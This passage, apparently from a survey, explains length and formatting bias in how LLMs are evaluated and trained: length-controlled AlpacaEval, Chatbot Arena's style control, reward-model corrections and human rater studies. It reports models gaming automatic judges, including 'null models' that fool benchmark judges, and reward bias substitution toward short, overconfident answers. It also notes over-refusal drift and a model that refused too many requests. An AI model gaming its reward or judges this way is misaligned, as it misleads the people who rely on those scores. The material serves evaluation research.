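With the length control, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the three prompts ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and Mixtral's three scores hardly differed from one another. Relative to each model's average score, the spread across the prompts fell from about 25% to 10%. The improvement was less uniform in percentage points. The range for the June 2023 GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew from 5.4 to 6.2. The remaining gaps may be bias that the regression missed, or they may reflect a real loss of quality when answers leave things out.

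Dubois and colleagues also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. They call it only a "silver standard" because its users may also be swayed by surface features. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the corrected one. The bootstrap p-value for the difference is 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the evidence of improvement is only suggestive. If the improvement is real, it implies that GPT-4 Turbo rewarded length more than Arena voters did, since removing the length term brought the rankings closer.

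The correction raised most proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers. The June 2023 GPT-4 rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Dubois and colleagues report that the biggest drops in rank were among open models trained with RLHF, a label they apply broadly enough to include methods such as DPO. They consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias, though the same pattern would appear if developers had made their models wordy unintentionally.

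The effect was large for a model from the company Snorkel, built on a Mistral model with DPO. It picked the best of 16 answers to each question. Its answers were 2.3 times as long as those of the June 2023 GPT-4, and its raw win rate was 34.9%, more than twice GPT-4's. After the correction the two were tied, at 30.0% and 30.2%, which is still surprisingly good for an open model of that kind. Choosing among 16 answers may have helped a lot, or the judge may have favored something other than length.

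### Simpler corrections, and a way to cheat

Others had already suggested simpler corrections, such as a length-balanced win rate. This averages a model's win rate on questions where its answer is longer than the comparison model's with its win rate on questions where its answer is shorter. Suppose a model wins 50% of the 700 questions where its answer is longer and 20% of the 105 where it is shorter. Its raw win rate is 46%, and its balanced win rate is 35%. The weakness of this method is that the 105 questions now account for half the score.

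A length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length between the two models' answers. It is easy to compute, but the result no longer has the properties of a win rate.

To test how easily someone could cheat, Dubois and colleagues altered GPT-4's outputs. They kept the answers that were much better than the comparison model's and about as long, and cut the others to a few characters. The altered system's raw win rate was 3.7%. But nearly all its losses came with very short answers, so a regression without safeguards attributed them to length and estimated a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. The group then penalized large length coefficients, so that the regression would attribute as much of the result as possible to the model before attributing any to length. This lowered the estimate to 12.2%.

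| Score | Points gained by truncation | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Relative spread across the three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.0 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 0.95 | 15% |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 0.96 | 15% |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 0.98 | 10% |

The length-balanced score fared worst because the few long answers left were all good and made up half of the average. The regression did best except on truncation, where normalizing was safer. Even with its safeguard, the regression more than tripled the score of a system that gave almost no answer to most questions.

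### What equal length leaves out

One limitation Dubois and colleagues list is that their method assumes people want to compare models as if their answers were the same length. Users see the answers at their actual lengths. Falcon 7B's answers averaged less than a quarter of the length of GPT-4 Turbo's, so its corrected score is a guess about how it would do if the two models' answers were equally long.

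A more serious objection is that a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more useful material. The regression treats length as a mediator, a variable through which a model's identity affects the verdict, and estimates the effect that remains when length is held fixed. This removes every gain that came through length, whether or not the extra text was useful. If RLHF had taught a model to add three useful exercises to its handwriting advice, length control could remove much of the resulting gain in win rate, along with any gain from padding. When a model has grown wordier, its raw win rate therefore probably overstates its improvement, and its length-controlled win rate may understate it.

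Other cues, such as lists or headings, can still affect a judge's score after length is controlled for. Soumik warns that a preference for heavy formatting could put models trained on plainer text at a disadvantage, and Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fake references swayed both language-model and human judges. Dubois and colleagues point out that the regression could include more features, such as the presence of lists, but someone has to identify each feature before it can be added.

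In a check of whether judges favored their own answers, Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo as judge gave it 32.7%. Still, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the five models they judged in the same order.

False content that looks informative is harder to handle, because it can be as short as true content. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges of answers about images. The judges chose the better answer more than 65% of the time on the original data, where the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Because the task involved images, the size of the effect may not carry over to text.

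Groups also began to tune their models for the corrected score. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) used AlpacaEval 2.0 to choose between variants of DPO, and raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 22.9% to 51.7%. The training probably fitted the model to the judge's preferences, of which length is only one. That is more likely than the literal reading of the score, in which an 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 Turbo at equal length.

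In an extreme case, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) deliberately attacked the benchmarks with "null models", which return the same text whatever the instruction. The best null model had a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time. Its raw win rate was 76.9%, so the length correction raised its score because its output was short, even though it ignored the instructions. Null models also matched or beat the best verified models on MT-Bench, scoring 9.55 out of ten, and on Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with an automatic judge.

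We can infer little about ordinary open models from this result, because the attack worked by confusing the judge about what it was comparing. Null models that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. But the result shows that a high length-controlled win rate isn't enough to establish quality, since anyone who read one null-model answer would have seen the problem.

### Taking length out of training

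Correcting a benchmark for length does not make a wordy model more concise. Singhal and colleagues found that length penalties and filters during PPO often lowered the win rate or made training fail, so other researchers changed what the reward measures.

Dubois and colleagues describe a training approach that Shen and colleagues used in 2023 and Chen, Zhu and colleagues used in their 2024 method, ODIN. The reward model learns to predict both an answer's length and its reward, and training separates the two so that the reward should no longer depend on length.

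If longer answers really are better on average, even a perfect reward would correlate with length, and forcing that correlation to zero would remove some of what people wanted. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues found that separating length from reward and balancing the preference data by length both made the reward model less accurate, particularly on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

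DPO has no separate reward model to correct, but it has an implicit one. The implicit reward of an answer is the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO-trained models sometimes write answers much longer than either answer in their training pairs. Park and colleagues (2024) responded with a length penalty. In Zhao and colleagues' formulation, it subtracts a fixed amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token in the answer.

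The KL-penalized objective shows what this does to training. If the model should maximize the labelers' reward minus $\alpha$ per token, then at the optimum the labelers' reward equals $\lambda r(x,y) + \alpha\,\mathrm{len}(y)$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability of the recorded choice, with $y_w$ as the winning answer and $y_l$ as the losing one:

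$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\lambda\left[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right] + \alpha\left[\mathrm{len}(y_w)-\mathrm{len}(y_l)\right]\Big)$$

Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, as in ordinary DPO, but length now accounts for part of each choice. Say that $\alpha$ is 0.005 and the two answers differ by 200 tokens. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the formula gives the longer answer a 0.73 probability of winning and the shorter answer 0.27. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the formula gives to the outcome that did not occur, so a pair that the shorter answer won produces an update about 2.7 times as large as a pair that the longer answer won. In ordinary DPO the two updates would be equal at the start.

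Another method, SimPO, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token instead of the total. Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to ordinary DPO and consistently got shorter answers than without it. Both formulas adjust for length in the same way whether or not the extra tokens are useful.

### When one bias replaces another

By 2026 the developers of several leading reward models had curated their preference data to avoid rewarding verbosity. *One Bias After Another* suggests that these efforts can go too far, which would explain why four of its five reward models did worse when the correct solution was verbose.

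The same paper proposes a repair for finished reward models. For each question, the researchers recorded the reward model's internal activations, the numbers in its last layer, on a verbose correct answer and on a concise one. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $p$ associated with length. They then removed each answer's component along that direction:

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

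The score is then computed from what remains. This narrowed the gap between verbose and concise answers whether the model had favored length or penalized it, without significantly lowering accuracy on a standard test of reward models. It also reduced some other biases, including one against expressions of uncertainty. That bias had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6% when a correct answer opened by admitting that the writer wasn't entirely sure. The method did not work well on biases toward flattery or toward the style of particular language models.

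*Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with that paper, tested what happens when training removes only the reward for length. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each setting four times.

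| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average answer length (tokens) | MMLU, multiple choice | TriviaQA, free answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 192 | 60% | 56% | 81% |
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But at the highest penalty, the model answered far fewer free-form trivia questions correctly, while its stated confidence rose slightly. The researchers call this reward bias substitution. In their account, a model that can't gain reward by writing more learns to gain it in other ways. Hedging takes more words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a length penalty pushes the model towards short, confident answers.

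The penalty caused the loss of accuracy, since accuracy didn't change in training without it, but it is less clear why. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward model scored these answers higher for confidence. A heavy penalty may have damaged the model's free-form answers, although the steady multiple-choice score suggests that it kept its knowledge. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty is also wide, from 29% to 52%, and the experiment used one model, one reward model and one dataset.

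A 2025 study by Miao and colleagues, which the paper cites, offers some support. It applied the length penalty that Singhal and colleagues had used to three newer open models. The win rate still fell late in training, and the models drifted towards refusing too often. Training pressure could also shift towards sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people who had asked an online forum whether they were in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for the model and the question. In the GRPO experiment, though, a test of whether the model gave up its answers under pushback showed no significant change.

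### Why a corrected reward can pass its test and still fail

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tested existing corrections on five reward models. One, published by Huang and colleagues in 2025, fits a curve to the relation between score and length over answers to many prompts, then subtracts that curve from every score. On AlpacaEval's instructions, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when measured across prompts. Within sets of 64 answers to the same prompt, however, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for the four newer reward models the correlation was negative after the correction.

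These results are compatible because some questions call for longer answers and also get higher scores. Over many prompts, score then rises with length even if length doesn't affect the reward model's scores on any one question. Subtracting the overall trend then penalizes longer answers to the same question. PPO learns from answers to the same prompt and best-of-$n$ sampling chooses among them, so this penalty affects both.

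The researchers used each corrected reward model to choose the best of the 64 answers and compared its choice with the uncorrected model's. On AlpacaEval's instructions, length-controlled win rates ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, and two of the five reward models did significantly worse than before correction. One also lost 3.6 points of accuracy on maths problems. The method that removes a direction from the activations did better, improving four of the five on AlpacaEval, but the fifth fell to 46.2%. Some of these differences may come from the metric, because the researchers note that length-controlled win rates still change with answer length.

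The paper proves that testing reward models more thoroughly on a fixed set of answers can't solve the problem. It constructs four cases with the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every score on those answers is identical. The cases differ only in the language model at the start of training. After training, one model has improved, one has improved but picked up a different bias, one is worse because of such a bias, and one is worse because the correction removed too much. The proof shows that such cases exist but not how often they occur.

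The researchers also surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce such biases. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, two of them only when the researchers repeated the tests themselves. Another 12 reported better results from the optimized model but did not measure enough other features to rule out a new bias. By the paper's rather demanding standard, none of the 30 had shown that it removed a bias without creating another.

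To get that evidence, the paper recommends optimizing against the corrected reward, at least briefly, from two or more different starting models, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers. A university group could easily do this, since the paper's own experiments needed at most one GPU at a time or API access to models.

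## Do human raters avoid the length problem?

Human raters also tend to prefer longer answers, and studies that compared people with GPT-4 found preferences of roughly similar strength. That weakens much of the evidence about automatic judges, because researchers usually check a judge by comparing its choices with people's. Dubois and colleagues, for example, supported their length correction by showing that it moved AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. If Arena voters also favor long answers, a corrected ranking can match theirs and still reward length.

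### People and GPT-4 on the same answers

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, using 20 prompts per language on health, finance and local culture. The human raters worked for Karya, a data company that recruits in rural and marginalized communities across India. They saw two answers on a smartphone with the model names hidden, chose the better one or declared a tie, and recorded a spoken reason. Three workers judged each of the 21,690 pairs, and the majority decided. GPT-4 judged the same pairs with similar instructions.

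The workers and GPT-4 both favored the longer answer, the workers slightly more. GPT-4 chose it about 60% of the time when the answers differed by 40 to 100 words. The preference grew with the difference in length up to 100 words, then weakened. Watts and colleagues suspect that the very long answers contained gibberish, since language models often write poorly in these languages.

The study measured preferences for length but had no separate measure of quality, so it can't show how much of those preferences was bias. Studies also disagree on who favors length more. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer answer slightly less often than its simulated annotators did, and GPT-4 seems to have favored length more than Anthropic's crowdworkers. Which group favors length more probably depends on the raters and the answers, so we can't assume that people are less swayed by length than GPT-4 was.

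The workers had one clear advantage over GPT-4. When people had marked both answers in a pair as containing invented content, GPT-4 picked a winner 87% of the time. The workers did so less often, but still 53% of the time. This comparison favors the workers somewhat, because people also supplied the labels. Watts and colleagues read through examples and found that people liked good formatting, everyday language and explanations with examples.

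### Errors that raters miss

A rater can see in a few seconds that an answer is fluent, confident and neatly laid out, but checking its facts may take several minutes and a search engine. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how far this affects people's ratings. The study covered 900 answers to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice, drawn from four language models and the human-written originals. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, such as repetition, refusal or a factual mistake. A different group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by their own standards.

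The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted the overall score from the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less. Workers also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

Asking workers separate questions did not make their judgments fully independent. As an attention check, some pairs included an answer that the same model had written to a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers form an overall impression first and then find errors to match.

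In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone of the answers by instructing the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked the errors again, and the researchers carefully checked 300 answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

| Tone requested | Factual errors, crowdworkers | Factual errors, researchers | Misstated prompt, crowdworkers | Misstated prompt, researchers |
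|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors in far fewer answers than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. The researchers rated only about 60 answers per tone, so the rise in their figures from 20.3% to 24.6% could easily be chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' 2.2% and the researchers' 24.6% is much too large to be chance. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, and they say their own ratings are not strictly unbiased.

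The workers had instructions to look facts up, but their pay suggests they spent little time on each pair of answers. They earned £0.60 for each pair they checked for errors, and the median pay was over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes to check two answers for a list of possible errors.

Quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. They also correlated with assertiveness (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assertive. Both length and confidence give a hurried reader a reason to trust an answer without checking it. Models trained on such ratings may learn to sound surer than they should. At the same quality score, workers rated Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, as more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and it is weak, since the two models differ in many other ways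 and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

### How Arena votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena collects its judgments from volunteers (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). A visitor types any prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models, and can keep chatting before voting for one of the models, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't judge by reputation (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Between April 2023 and January 2024, about 90,000 users cast about 240,000 votes on 50 models.

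The ranking comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, which gives each model one score. The site shows closely matched pairs more often because separating them takes more votes. To compensate, each vote counts in inverse proportion to how often the site shows that pair. Each score has a confidence interval, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so several models can share a rank.

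Chiang and colleagues expect most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying out new models. They warn that prompts typed into a chat site may not resemble work in specialized fields. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most votes reflect a first answer.

To test the votes, the group had Berkeley graduate students rejudge 160 battles in which GPT-4 Turbo faced Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. The students did not see the models' names, checked facts with a search engine, and spent three to five minutes on each battle. Voters agreed with the students 73% to 83% of the time. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time on the Llama battles and 79% on the GPT-3.5 battles.

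| Share of battles GPT-4 Turbo won | Arena voters | Student 1 | Student 2 | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Llama 2 13B | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% | 78.8% |
| Against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% | 79.4% |

Everyone preferred GPT-4 Turbo by a wide margin, but the voters and GPT-4 as a judge both gave the weaker models more wins than either student did. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and students to voters' mistakes, including overlooked factual errors. Missed errors would help weaker models most, since those models presumably make more of them. The sample is small, and the students themselves differed by seven points on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

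### Style control

In July 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that ranked surprisingly high on the Arena. The Interconnects newsletter commentary *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, based on a reading of the model's battles, attributes this partly to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini's opponent in many of those battles, also refused a few too many requests.

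The site's operators responded with an analysis that they called style control. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. For models A and B, the probability that A wins becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\right)$$

where the $\beta$ terms are the models' scores, $z_k$ is the difference in feature $k$ and $\gamma_k$ is its effect on the vote. For length, $z$ is a normalized version of the difference divided by the sum, $(\mathrm{len}_A - \mathrm{len}_B)/(\mathrm{len}_A + \mathrm{len}_B)$. Twenty extra tokens count for a lot when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and hardly at all when they have 500 and 520 (0.02).

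Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the operators normalized each feature to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer beats an equally strong opponent about 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The regression also accounts for which models wrote the answers, so strong models that happen to write long answers don't inflate the estimate, as they do in a raw count of wins for longer answers.

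| Overall rank, August 2024 | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Voters had put GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but after the correction both ranked well below it. LMSYS lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and on a set of harder prompts it rose only from fourth to third.

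Formatting moved some ranks more than length did, even though its coefficients were small. This may be partly because long answers tend to contain more lists. When the operators left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so the formatting-only ranks probably include part of the effect of length.

Like length-controlled AlpacaEval, style control removes the benefit of length even when the length is useful. The operators acknowledge that a worked explanation of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and better, and they hoped to settle the matter with randomized trials. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025), in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended the method to emoji and emotional tone because recent models seemed more expressive than earlier ones. They again called the analysis observational, and planned to add the new control to every category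 of the leaderboard.

### Tuning for votes

By 2025 a high Arena rank had become valuable publicity for companies. In April, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released to the public. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) noted that the Arena's rules did not guarantee that the two versions would match.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined two million battles and 243 models on Chatbot Arena. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. In March 2025, just before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. The study found no private tests by academic labs.

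Publishing the best of several scores raises the result even when the models are identical, because every score is partly luck. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap, but a company could still benefit by publishing only the higher score. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies should score about 20 points above its true level.

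New votes on the published model would gradually remove that kind of gain, but not a gain from choosing the version whose style voters like best. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is slightly smaller than the estimated 43-point advantage from longer answers. The paper's simulations of larger searches are less helpful because it summarizes them inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

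Companies also get data from the site, since their models receive the prompts that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of all the data, OpenAI 20.4%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. They also fine-tuned a model on mixes containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from none to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The experiment shows how much a model can gain by learning the Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't measure the effect on human votes, because an automatic judge scores ArenaHard.

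The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the evidence did not support one of the claims made about it, and defended the platform's integrity. It also explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. The largest labs often have several of the best models, so this policy accounts for at least part of the imbalance in data, but it does not answer the objection to choosing among private scores.

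Broader criticism has also drawn on *The Leaderboard Illusion*. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards of this kind measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. That fairly describes a vote on a single answer, but it is too dismissive if it implies that persuasiveness is unrelated to quality, since the students who checked facts also preferred GPT-4 Turbo.

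### Rating conciseness on its own

A single vote does not record why a rater chose one answer over another. *HELM Instruct*, a Stanford project by Zhang, Mai and colleagues from February 2024, illustrates this with a question about smelly gym shoes. One answer suggests washing them or using a deodorizer, in two sentences. The other gives seven tips and explains each. A reader could reasonably prefer the first for its brevity or the second for its detail.

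Their evaluators therefore scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 5, on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The evaluators were Mechanical Turk workers, workers from the company Scale, GPT-4 and Claude. They rated four models on seven sets of prompts, six of them from AlpacaEval. Both groups of workers had to pass a 17-example test. Mechanical Turk workers passed if their ratings were within one point of the researchers' ratings on more than 85% of the examples, a lenient standard on a five-point scale.

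The models scored lowest on helpfulness and conciseness, and both GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) and Claude gave lower marks for conciseness than the human raters did. A judge that favored longer answers in overall comparisons could therefore still mark answers down for wordiness when asked about it directly. Part of the length problem seems to come from asking for one overall choice, which leaves the judge to decide how much brevity matters.

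Separate scores solve only part of the problem. Evaluators disagreed most about conciseness and understandability, so the scores for conciseness, the criterion most relevant to length, were among the least reliable. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study let their general impression of an answer affect their judgment of its facts, and the same could happen here. The five criteria also don't explicitly include factual accuracy. Someone still has to decide how much each score should count, although separate scores make that decision visible.

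Having two raters score an answer on all five criteria cost a modest $0.76 before platform charges, or $0.38 per rater. AlpacaFarm had paid about $0.30 for a single overall choice.

### Which comparisons a preference vote can settle

People are the best authority on what they like. A blind vote with enough voters can show which of two chatbots people would rather use for everyday questions, even if they prefer it for its tone or layout. It can also rank models that differ widely in quality. For example, voters, students and GPT-4 all put GPT-4 Turbo well ahead of Llama 2 13B.

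Votes are much less reliable when two models are close and one of them writes more. A length advantage of around 40 points could reorder many neighboring models on the Arena. Voters also can't tell which model makes fewer factual errors unless they know the subject or have time to check. Someone asking for handwriting advice can judge whether it is easy to follow and worth trying, but someone asking who made Berlin is unlikely to notice a false claim that Bismarck was its mayor.

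Length often makes it difficult to compare a preference-trained model with its own SFT starting point, which usually writes less. If human raters prefer the trained model, that is a real result, showing that people like its answers better. To find out whether the added text is accurate and useful, a group needs to compare answers of similar length, using raters with the time and knowledge to check them.

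## What did frontier labs' human evaluation provide that academic groups lacked?

Frontier labs trained their raters and kept good ones for the length of a project, drew prompts from real customers, and collected new judgments as their models changed. A university group could have paid for much of this for one final evaluation, but could hardly have paid for it throughout a model's development. The labs' raters also tended to favor longer text, but OpenAI measured the effect of length on its own results in 2020, three years before Singhal and colleagues did so for open models.

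### How OpenAI trained raters to judge summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used SFT, a reward model and PPO to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They designed their rating process to avoid a problem from 2019, when Ziegler and colleagues trained models on human feedback and got summaries that the raters liked but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

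To avoid a repeat, Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early raters, and then wrote instructions. They hired more raters through Upwork, a freelancing site, and the labeling companies Scale and Lionbridge. New raters went through paid training, where they sometimes saw right after a comparison which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour, so raters could not earn more by rushing.

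Before reading a post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The rater then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Each rater got 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and discuss disagreements with them. Raters and researchers also had a shared chat room, office hours and occasional video calls, and the researchers fired the weakest raters.

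On summaries from the smaller SFT model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another. On the hardest pairs, in which both summaries came from the same PPO model, researchers agreed only about 65% of the time, but about 95% of the time when they had discussed the pair. Careful discussion therefore settles many disagreements, although some of the increase may come from people deferring to colleagues.

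### The length check of 2020

The PPO models learned to write summaries near the top of the allowed length, so Stiennon and colleagues warned that length could account for much of the improvement. They had anticipated this and kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long, so the model and human summaries overlapped in length. Singhal and colleagues had much less overlap on WebGPT, where PPO more than doubled the average length.

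They then fitted a logistic regression to their human comparisons, using only the source of each summary and the ratio of the two lengths. Written as a formula, the probability that a rater prefers summary $y_i$ to summary $y_j$ is

$$P(y_i \succ y_j) = \sigma\left(\theta_i - \theta_j + \phi \log\frac{\mathrm{len}(y_i)}{\mathrm{len}(y_j)}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the model or human writer behind each summary and $\phi$ is the effect of length. The logarithm makes a 30-token summary against a 25-token one count the same as 48 tokens against 40. Setting the length term to zero gives the preference at equal length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval used much the same method four years later, with GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts in place of human ones.

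Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter PPO model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, and adjusting for length lowered this to about 65%. In log-odds, the model's lead fell from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for roughly a quarter of it. Length explained about a third of the PPO model's lead over the SFT model of the same size, so about two thirds of the gain from RLHF remained.

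These results are much better than those Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, where 98% of the reward gain was associated with length. But OpenAI measured human preferences, while Singhal and colleagues measured a reward model's scores. The 48-token limit also left little room for padding. We can't tell how much of the difference came from better raters and how much from the limit.

The correction may also have removed some real improvement, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. Raters scored summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and the PPO models beat the SFT models on all four, particularly coverage. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that the best length depends on how much a reader values coverage over brevity.

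The length effect was larger in news summaries. Raters gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the human-written summary. The three sentences were about 50% longer, and would have scored an estimated 5.68 at the same length as the human-written summaries, based on a regression. Length therefore accounted for about four fifths of the gap.

This result surprised the researchers, so they read a sample of the judgments and the raters' explanations. In 20 of 143 cases, raters preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. The human-written summary left out a key point in 13 of these cases, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. The researchers decided that the raters had been reasonable and that the dataset's summaries were at fault, which they could not have learned from a win rate alone.

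Their reward models had a clearer length bias than their raters. People edited summaries to improve them, and the researchers then tested whether other people and the reward model preferred the edited version:

| Effect of the edit on length | Other people preferred the edit | The 6.7B reward model preferred the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 76.2% | 66.0% |
| Longer | 88.6% | 89.2% |

The main text gives a slightly lower figure, 62.6%, for the reward model on shortening edits. People also accepted lengthening edits more often than shortening ones, perhaps because a short summary is easier to improve by adding something.

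The length check required no special resources. OpenAI fitted a two-feature regression to comparisons it had already collected, and any academic group in 2023 with a list of verdicts and answer lengths could have done the same. OpenAI had also published its 64,832 comparisons.

### Customers' prompts and a second group of raters

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale. A screening test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were best. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and said which groups' concerns they felt able to judge. The cutoffs were about 75% agreement and a writing score of six out of seven, but the researchers made the final choice subjectively.

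The test prompts came from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its Playground website. None of these customers had prompts in the training data, so the model could not do well just by learning one customer's habits. The researchers suspected that people who used the early InstructGPT models wrote prompts that suited those models, so they also evaluated the models on prompts sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly.

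Raters scored each answer from 1 to 7, answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it, and ranked all the answers to the prompt. The questions covered whether the answer followed the instruction, met explicit constraints such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", made things up, or gave harmful advice. Ouyang and colleagues at first also asked whether answers were potentially harmful, but dropped that question because raters had to guess how someone would use the text.

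They also had raters put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. This made the final evaluations stricter than the labeling used to train the model.

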